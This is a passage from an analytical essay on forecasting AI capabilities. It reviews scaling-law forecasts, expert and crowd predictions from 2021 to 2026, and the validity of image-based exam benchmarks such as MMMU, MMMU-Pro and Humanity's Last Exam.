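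Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study and found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered too widely to be useful or showed no trend. These were ordinary, well-known tests, so an unusual choice of tasks doesn't explain the irregular results.

The trends also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer choices. On another task, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or on computer code. Many of the models were small, and in one of the two studies none had more than a billion parameters. Some trends that look flat at that scale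 might become clear over a wider range, as happened with BoolQ, a reading test. Developers making forecasts have the same problem, though, because they only have small models to work from.

More flexible methods have reduced the errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of many open models to predict how scores tend to develop. Its average error was 1.99% across 66 tasks, against 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. However, the network uses a model's scores from earlier in its development, which gives it an easier starting point than OpenAI had for GPT-4. A low average error could also hide a few large misses, such as a failure to predict a sudden new ability.

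Another approach adds the conditions of the test to the formula. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts scores from training computation and the amount of text a model receives with each question. The formula worked for versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It suits tasks where performance depends on the length of the input, an effect that loss alone would not reveal.

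### Reasoning and better training methods

The outsider's forecast went from computation to loss and from loss to ability. Both steps have become less reliable since GPT-4.

Reasoning models have weakened the link between loss and ability, because developers measure loss before the reinforcement learning that teaches these models to reason. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, gives almost the same loss, about 0.904, for OpenAI's GPT-4o and its first full reasoning model, o1. Yet on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. A later reasoning model, o3, scores 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, has a much lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

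Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. (The two companies measure loss on different data, so one can't compare the 0.279 with OpenAI's figures.)

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, but that would not affect the comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning models.

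The relation between computation and loss has changed because training methods keep improving, so the same computation now produces a stronger model. A scaling law holds only for one combination of data, network design and training procedure, which is why OpenAI trained its small models by the same method as GPT-4.

Estimates of how fast training recipes improve vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including gains from later stages of training. At 16-fold a year, a forecaster using a scaling law two years out of date would overestimate the computation needed by a factor of 256, compared with a factor of 9 at threefold a year.

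Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest models used 10^19 FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the split may be different for large models.

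A 2020 paper with Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, as first author helped establish scaling laws for language models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still regards loss as an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But 机器之心 reports that he also said algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, so total training computation is a much poorer guide to ability than loss. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, data generation and reinforcement learning.

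Even the trend in loss can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who had extended the earlier line would have badly underestimated the models of late 2026.

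One way round these problems is to forecast scores without relying on training computation. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of forecasting AI agents' performance, including some that used a model's release date or users' ratings of its answers. Forecasts based on release dates reflect progress from every source, including reasoning and better data, but they assume that progress will continue at its old pace. OpenAI's loss figures show how suddenly that pace can change. People can take account of such changes when they make forecasts, but those forecasts then depend on their judgement.

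### Abilities that nobody forecast

OpenAI still can't say in advance which abilities its models will gain, though it has more data on them than anyone else. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. Major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity came below 0.8. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that none of this was obvious beforehand. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. OpenAI may not be testing for them.

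The averaging that makes loss predictable also hides individual skills. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 100,000, and a model without it has 5 extra bits of loss on each of those tokens. Acquiring the skill would lower the model's average loss by only 0.00005 bits, far too little to notice. Two models with the same loss could easily differ in whether they had the skill.

Forecasting from small models therefore works best for the loss of a larger model built the same way, and for average success on tasks the small models sometimes manage. If the small models never succeed at a task, their results don't indicate whether a larger model will. Hindsight Neglect shows that even a steady decline in performance as models grow is weak evidence of a lasting limit. Both of OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-4 were about computer code, so they gave no indication of how well it would perform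 visual tasks such as counting the cars in a photograph.

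## Forecasts made by experts and crowds

Since 2021, several groups have published forecasts of AI abilities based on people's judgement, and many of these can now be checked because their dates have passed.

### Exam scores from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters according to their accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two were MMLU and MATH. The third tested whether a system could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could recognise objects in small images altered to fool it.

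For 2022, the forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU and 12.7% on MATH, but the results were 67.5% and 50.3%. The best MATH score at the start of the contest had been 6.9%. The forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly high. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. Google published it on the day of the deadline, and the MATH forecast for 2022 would have looked much better if it had been published a day later.

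The forecasters gave a probability for each range of scores, which shows how much the results should have surprised them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a score will fall between 50 and 64, a 5% chance that it will be lower and a 5% chance that it will be higher. The two 5% regions are called the tails. A score of 60 would make the forecast roughly right, but the forecaster had nearly ruled out a score of 68. Even a good forecaster should see one result in ten land in the tails. In Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results for 2022 landed far out in the upper tail. Of the other two, progress was somewhat faster than expected on videos and somewhat slower on the altered images.

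Hypermind's software contributed to the error by limiting how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. They gave only about a 25% chance that the best score would be above 50.3% in 2026, a level Minerva reached in 2022.

GPT-4 came out during the next round. By 30 June 2023 it held the MMLU record, at 86.4%, and a version with further training on mathematics held the MATH record, at 69.6%. In July 2022, Steinhardt had forecast medians of 82% for MMLU and 73% for MATH, and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus had given similar forecasts. Hypermind's medians at that time were 72.5% and 64.1%, and the MMLU result again fell far outside its forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt had estimated the likely gain from each possible improvement, such as larger models or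 more mathematical training text, and then adjusted upwards because his earlier forecasts had been too low. His MMLU forecast was closer to the result than the 79.4% that an outsider derived from scaling laws seven months later.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted 2024 scores on the MATH benchmark. The superforecasters, who had strong records on all kinds of questions, initially gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%. GPT-4 passed that level a year early. The AI experts did better, perhaps only because they had heard about the Minerva model in time.

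The result also depended on the rules, which did not allow a calculator. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. A forecast that GPT-4 would stay below 80% would therefore have been right only for the model without this common tool.

### Marcus's predictions about GPT-4

Forecasts of what a model will be unable to do are often much vaguer than forecasts of scores. The best-known ones for GPT-4 come from the scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus. On Christmas Day 2022, Marcus, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*, made seven predictions:

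| Prediction | Outcome for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| It will make many stupid errors that are hard to anticipate | Right, but with no number to check |
| It will solve many old test items but reason unreliably, especially in long scenarios | Right, but with no stated error rate |
| It will often invent facts, and others will eventually copy much of what it can do | Right, though "often" is undefined |
| Its output will be too unreliable to connect directly to other programs | Disputed: ChatGPT was using outside tools by mid-2023, though not always reliably |
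| It will not be AGI, and on its own will not beat Meta's Cicero at the board game Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or guide a versatile robot | Apparently right, and the easiest to test |
| It will not reliably follow human values, and people will find hidden biases within days or months | Right |
| Large language models will be only part of the route to AGI | Undecided |

When GPT-4 came out, Marcus called it amazing but also a failure, because it had not solved the problems of truthfulness and reliability (*GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures*). In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus (2025) judged that his seven predictions about GPT-4 had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the last still pending. He then reissued them for GPT-5, explaining in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5* that he had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" in the old essay and trimmed a few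 lines. GPT-5 scores 28 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so predictions that fit both models equally well, even if true, give little idea of how capable either one is.

Gary Marcus's critics pointed to specific errors that GPT-4 no longer made. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered questions Marcus had used to expose the failures of earlier models. A commenter objected that those questions might have been in its training data, and another replied that GPT-4 also answered rephrased versions correctly. Marcus had predicted that GPT-4 would solve many old test items, so this result doesn't refute him. The post also challenges him to write new questions that GPT-4 would fail and GPT-5 would mostly still fail, which would have tested his view much better.

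The writer Scott Alexander had already argued with Marcus about this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He offered to bet that he could find failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined because he expected Marcus to win. They disagreed about whether larger models would eventually stop making mistakes, which none of the first six predictions could settle.

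Marcus gave himself seven out of seven on his separate list of predictions for 2024, while a critic who reviewed the list at his request gave him about three and a quarter. Marcus called the review uncharitable. They disagreed, for example, about his prediction that there would be no massive advance, with GPT-5 either absent or disappointing. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year but did introduce reasoning models, so Marcus counted the prediction as right and the critic counted it as wrong.

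Some forecasters deliberately leave their predictions imprecise. The post *GPT-4 prediction* forecast that businesses would use GPT-4 for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3, but it says its author did not want to define the idea too precisely. Readers can therefore form an opinion about whether the forecast came true, but they can't score it.

### From GPT-4 to 2030

Steinhardt made much more specific claims in his 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. He argued that people underestimate progress in a fast-moving field because they tend to picture future systems as the best current one with a few reasonable improvements. He measured how fast models had been improving, extended those trends to 2030 and allowed for possible slowdowns.

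He expected a 2030 model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. That forecast seems to have come true about four years early. He also cited a crowd forecast that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2028. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that AI models won gold in 2025 and got perfect scores in 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model then solved ten research problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. Each solution cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems by October.

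Steinhardt also expected superhuman hacking. 80,000 Hours reports that AI has found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades, and has organised break-ins at real companies. Steinhardt guessed that a 2030 model could do several days' worth of human work before it needed correction. The longest time horizon in Epoch AI's database is already over 17 hours, or about two working days, though this measure allows for some failures.

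His forecast about learning has less support so far. He estimated that a million copies of a model could pool what they learned from users and gain the equivalent of 2,500 years of human experience in a day. Results from a benchmark based on a complex board game, introduced in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), suggest that AI still struggles to learn from experience. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose AI model could assemble a detailed toy Ferrari on its own by 2030. He was too cautious about mathematics, but he was right to expect that a model's strengths and weaknesses would differ from a person's.

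### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
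| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second figure in two of the rows is the score after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was still open.

Epoch AI judges that the forecasters did well on everything except Cybench. This is slightly generous on OSWorld, where the result rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI wrote its analysis. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was also partly luck. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before o3 appeared and about 10% above it afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled. On Cybench, many forecasters assumed that companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract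 scrutiny. SWE-bench was the only test on which the forecasters clearly overestimated the result. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that the project made the same mistake, forecasting a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

Effects outside the benchmarks were harder to predict. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave forecasters an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about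 0.6% did.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity and 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the forecast was a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, and OpenAI raised that level too. Epoch AI's explanation is that the forecasters underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training. Still, things with a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so this one result is weak evidence of a mistake. (OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, before anyone could score it.)

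Some forecasters also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell inside 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench, 70% of those for Cybench and 58% of those for revenue. Their revenue forecasts were therefore overconfident as well as too low.

The half of respondents who expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected this later. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that scores reveal much about real work. A year of accurate score forecasts is therefore not enough to establish whether current systems are close to being general.

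### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a second survey, which closed in January 2026. Its questions cover the year to 31 December, so the final results are not yet known. One question is what the highest score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index will be. Manifold has a betting market on the same question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* At one point, traders gave a 28% chance that the final score would be between 170 and 175. The leading model now scores 173.

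Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made ten forecasts for 2026 about practical tasks, and Planned Obsolescence scored them in August with help from two AI models. In each of five fields, she had chosen an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing and a harder one that she gave it about a 20% chance. AI had already completed the easier tasks in mathematics and video games, and probably the one in game design. But in logistics, it was unclear whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and clearly none had organised a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra found that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster overall than she had expected.

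Cotra's harder mathematics task was to write a paper that a top journal would publish. AI had produced results that seemed good enough, but several people told her that it could not explain them well enough to write the paper. The task had looked specific in January, but it combined two abilities, producing results and explaining them. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she counted the forecast as fulfilled in spirit.

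Long-range forecasts differ widely between groups of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a panel gave in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. By contrast, half of the AI Digest respondents expected an even more demanding milestone to be reached by 2030.

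The panel seems to have underestimated the current pace of progress in its short-range forecasts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This doesn't show that the 2050 forecast for AGI is too late, since the definition of AGI covers far more than software.

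### The Marcus and Brundage test

In December 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks they set by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it would. He will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in January 2025.

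Four of the tasks are ones that an ordinary adult might manage:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two require an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description

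The other four are at or near the limit of human ability:

- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make Nobel-level scientific discoveries
- convert published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

A panel of judges will decide. The tasks may not need ten entirely separate systems, and each should be possible for about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Fewer than eight would be much weaker evidence of narrowness, because most people could not do the last six tasks either.

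The judges have not yet ruled, but results from 2026 bear on several tasks. OpenAI published computer-checkable versions of its ten mathematical solutions, whereas the bet requires such versions of 20 out of 20 existing papers from different areas of mathematics. AI solutions to old problems may count towards the discovery task if the judges accept mathematics as science. AI agents have written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, but both had bugs.

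The evidence on games is mixed. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, but the game is old and has plenty of guides online. In Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, AI agents using software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

Long-form writing may be the biggest obstacle for Brundage. In August 2026, Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. If AI fails both the Pulitzer and the Oscar tasks, it will have to succeed at all eight others.

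## Exam-style benchmarks with images

Most of the exams in those forecasts test what a model can do with text. Other benchmarks use exam questions that come with a picture, such as a diagram, a medical scan or a page of sheet music. These questions are meant to test both whether a model can see the picture and whether it knows the subject. Models can answer many of them without the picture, so a high score is not necessarily evidence of both.

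### How the exams are built

MMMU, the best known of these benchmarks, tests college-level knowledge. About 50 college students gathered its 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects (Yue, Ni and colleagues, *MMMU*, 2023). About 94% are multiple-choice, usually with four options, and the rest ask for a short answer. Law is missing because too few of its problems depend on a picture. The pictures are mainly printed material, with 3,184 diagrams and 2,267 tables but only 770 photographs, according to the benchmark's website (Yue, Ni and colleagues, *A Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark for Expert AGI*).

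The human baseline comes from 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who each answered 30 questions in their own field. They could consult their textbooks but not the internet. The worst, middle and best scores were 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. Because each student covered only one subject, each of these scores must combine the results of 30 people. A model's score on the whole exam is therefore compared with the combined score of a group of specialists, although they are students and not professionals.

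GPT-4V scored 56.8% on the 900 questions the students answered, where random guessing scores 22.1%. On the main test set of 10,500 questions it scored 55.7%, with scores by field ranging from 76.3% in the humanities and social sciences to 41.7% in technology and engineering. Expert annotators examined 150 of its errors and attributed 35% to perception (such as misjudging the order of items in a picture), 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning.

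Some MMMU questions can be answered without the picture. One shows a cartoon about the Grange, an American farmers' organisation, and asks which group supported it most. A model that knows some history can choose "Western farmers" without looking. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) removed such questions to make *MMMU-Pro*. They gave four language models each MMMU question ten times without its images, and discarded the question if at least three of the models got it right more than half the time. They then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their pictures. They also made a second version of each of the 1,730 questions left, as a photograph or screenshot, so that the model had to read the question from the image too. The official score is the average of the scores on the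 two versions.

The human baseline for this harder exam, 73.0% to 85.4%, is an estimate, because nobody took the exam to set it. The team reused the students' original answers and substituted a random choice from the new options where a student had not written out a solution. It also assumed that people would do equally well with screenshots.

GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU and 64.7% on the filtered questions with their original options. Adding options cut this to 54.0%, and presenting the questions as screenshots cut it to 49.7%. Part of the drop from adding options comes from fewer lucky guesses, because random guessing scores 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the new ones. If GPT-4o had lost only lucky guesses, it would have scored about 59%. It presumably lost the other five points by choosing the new wrong answers. Yue and colleagues found that models often pick the option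 that looks closest. GPT-4o could transcribe the screenshots' text with 92% accuracy, so reading them was not the main difficulty.

MathVista covers only mathematics, including geometry and quantitative reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin et al., 2026) groups it with MMMU as a test whose scores mix perception, language, prior knowledge and reasoning. A wrong answer on either exam doesn't show which of these failed.

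Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers dozens of subjects and was designed to be hard for models. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for $500,000 in prizes. Human reviewers saw a question only if several leading models had failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. About 13,000 of 70,000 submissions reached human review, and the finished exam has 2,500 questions. About 14% require an image and 24% are multiple-choice. Scale Labs gives no human baseline. The first models tested scored below 10%, but selecting questions that leading models had failed made low scores almost inevitable.

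### Scores in late 2026

The best models now score higher than the students on MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89%. Artificial Analysis asks each of 1,730 ten-option questions once and apparently omits the screenshot version, so the fair comparisons are GPT-4o's 54.0% and the students' estimated best of 85.4%. Artificial Analysis does not list MathVista among its current evaluations.

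Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* reports results on an easier version with four options. By September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.6%, and six models were above the students' best score of 88.6%. The scores have a standard deviation of about one point, so the exam could barely separate the leaders, and Vals AI has stopped running it. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while the related Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.9%. The lower score looks like a problem with the harness, which may have failed to recognise the model's answers.

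The highest score on the original MMMU is harder to establish. *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) credits Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 92.8% but cites no source. The highest score on AI Stats, a site that collects published scores, is the 86% Alibaba reported for Qwen 3.6 Plus. On MMMU-Pro, Google DeepMind reports 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Vals AI reports 87.5% with four answer options per question.

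The 92.8% figure remains unconfirmed, but other models' results offer a rough check. On the original MMMU, developers report scores for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus that are two to three points higher than Vals AI's. Adding that difference to Gemini 3 Pro's 87.5% gives about 90%, so 92.8% is plausible but a little high.

On HLE, the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard is 54.8%. The leaderboard has no separate score for picture questions, and they make up too little of the exam for much to be inferred about them from the total. A model could reach 54.8% with every picture question right and 47% of the others, or with every picture question wrong and 64% of the others. Artificial Analysis uses HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, 272 of them with a picture, but a single overall score on it still doesn't separate performance on picture questions from the rest. HLE scores also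 depend on access to tools. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 37.5% to 45.8% when it could search and run code.

| Exam | Questions | Human baseline | Early score | Best listed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 11,550, mostly four-option | 76.2% to 88.6% (college seniors) | GPT-4V: 56.8% | 86% (self-reported) |
| MMMU-Pro, ten-option version | 1,730 | 73.0% to 85.4% (estimated) | GPT-4o: 54.0% | 89% |
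| Humanity's Last Exam, all questions | 2,500, of which 14% need a picture | None given | All models: below 10% | 54.8% |

### Answering without the picture

The simplest check on such scores is a text-only control, which withholds the picture and changes nothing else. If a model can reliably answer a question this way, the question does not require the picture. When Yue and colleagues included a control of this kind in 2023, GPT-4 scored 34.9% on MMMU from the text alone, compared with GPT-4V's 56.8%. Chen and colleagues, who developed another benchmark, MMStar, found in 2024 that models could reach 42.9% without the pictures. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without them.

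These figures come from different testers and slightly different sets of questions, but they suggest that models have become better at answering questions without the pictures. From GPT-4V to GPT-4o, the score with pictures rose by 12 points and the score without them rose by about 17. A model with more knowledge of a subject needs the picture for fewer questions, so better knowledge could account for the whole 12-point gain.

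One MMMU question asks for labels for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium. Meta's Llama 3, which could not receive the picture, noted that it saw no image and then correctly chose the standard order of the stages. *KMMMU* (2026), which describes a similar exam in Korean, reports that questions can remain solvable from text because the wording contains the decisive facts, general knowledge of the subject rules out the wrong options, or the form of the options gives the answer away. Scores on the Korean exam still fall sharply without the pictures.

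If a model scores 60% with pictures and 43% without them on a four-option exam, removing the pictures lowers its score by 17 points, or 28% of the full score. But both scores include lucky guesses. If the model picks at random whenever it can't answer a question, a score of 43% means that it can answer 24 questions in 100 and gets 19 of the other 76 right by chance. A score of 60% means that it can answer about 47 and gets about 13 right by chance. On this calculation, the model needs the pictures for about half of the questions it can answer.

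Even then, the control shows only which questions a model can answer without the picture. The model might still use the picture to answer those questions when it has one.

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, a 2026 audit, extends the control to four conditions. It gives models the picture and the question, only the picture, only the question, or neither, always with the answer options. A model that beats chance with only the options must be getting clues from them.

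Shortcuts in a benchmark's questions are easier to find than to remove. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes training a model on some of a benchmark's questions and answers, without the pictures, and then testing it the same way on the rest. If its score rises, the wording contains patterns that a model can exploit. On two benchmarks with questions written from templates, this training raised a small model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. Removing suspect questions from one of them, VSI-Bench, lowered a trained model's score without pictures from 44.7% to 32.0%.

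On MMMU, the small model learned little from the training, and removing the questions this method flagged worked no better than removing questions at random. The shortcuts in MMMU probably come mostly from subject knowledge, which is difficult to filter out permanently because newer models know more. The filter for MMMU-Pro used four models from 2024 or earlier. A model from late 2026 can probably answer some of the remaining questions without the picture, so its score of 89% may also come partly from the text alone.

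But a benchmark can leave much less room for shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and only 6.6% when the testers removed the images and other media. Some of the successes without media were luck. Asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, the model correctly answered no, but justified this with a distance it could not have seen. It also guessed correctly which side of someone a hockey puck had passed, a question it got wrong on all three attempts when the media were included. The gap between the two scores is strong evidence that the model uses visual information.

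### Contamination and faulty answer keys

A model may also answer correctly because the question was in its training data. To reduce this risk, MMMU's collectors chose questions whose answers appeared separately, such as at the back of a textbook. GPT-4V cannot have trained on MMMU, which was released only in November 2023, but its training data may include some of the textbooks. Newer models may have trained on the benchmark itself, since it has been public for three years.

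Outsiders can rarely measure contamination directly, because most developers don't publish their training data. In the experiment with the small model, training on some MMMU questions barely helped with others, which suggests that contamination would mostly help on questions a model had already seen. Testers can look for memorisation by comparing scores on public questions with scores on similar private ones. Scale Labs keeps a private set of HLE questions for this purpose but does not publish results from it.

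Annotators examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU and attributed 2% of them to mistakes in the benchmark. If that rate holds for all of GPT-4V's errors, these mistakes lowered its score by just under one percentage point. There are probably more faulty questions than this suggests, because the sample excludes any where GPT-4V's answer happened to match a wrong key.

The problem is much worse on HLE. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with subject experts and AI models. They accepted only 668 (27%) as originally released, repaired 1,143 (46%), and could not settle the remaining 689 (28%). Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Faults in the exam therefore accounted for a substantial part of the models' apparent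 limits. The picture questions may have a different error rate from the rest.

### From GPT-4V's score to today's

GPT-4V's score on MMMU fell from 76.1% on easy questions to 31.2% on hard ones, where weaker models did almost as well. Yue and colleagues suggested that this might reflect a current limitation of even the most advanced models. They were right to call the limitation current, since GPT-4o scored 12 points higher on the full exam about six months later.

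The next large gain probably came more from better reasoning than from better vision. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-4o scored between 62% and 64%, while o1, which has almost the same loss but was trained to reason, scored 77%. Yue and colleagues also found that faulty reasoning caused 46% of a sample of GPT-4o's errors on the screenshot questions. GPT-4V's low score was therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit on multimodal models, or even of how well they perceived images.

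Perception has probably improved too. GPT-4V got about 15% of MMMU questions wrong because of perception errors. A model that still made these errors at that rate could score at most about 85%, plus a few lucky guesses. The best models now score 89% on a version with more answer options and fewer questions that can be answered from the text alone.

That is evidence of skill with the textbook diagrams and tables that make up much of the exam, but not of general visual skill. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on MMMU-Pro but only 49.7% on the children's visual puzzles in BabyVision, where adults scored 94.1%. On HumanSightBench, which excludes questions that models can answer from text alone, the best model solved only 65.6%, even though Su and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of three attempts was right.

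## Tests of simple visual perception

Unlike picture-based exams, some benchmarks are designed to test almost nothing but visual perception, with questions most people can answer at a glance, such as whether two circles overlap. GPT-4V and its rivals did badly on these, which led to the claim that multimodal models are worse at visual perception than at reasoning.

### The GPT-4V period

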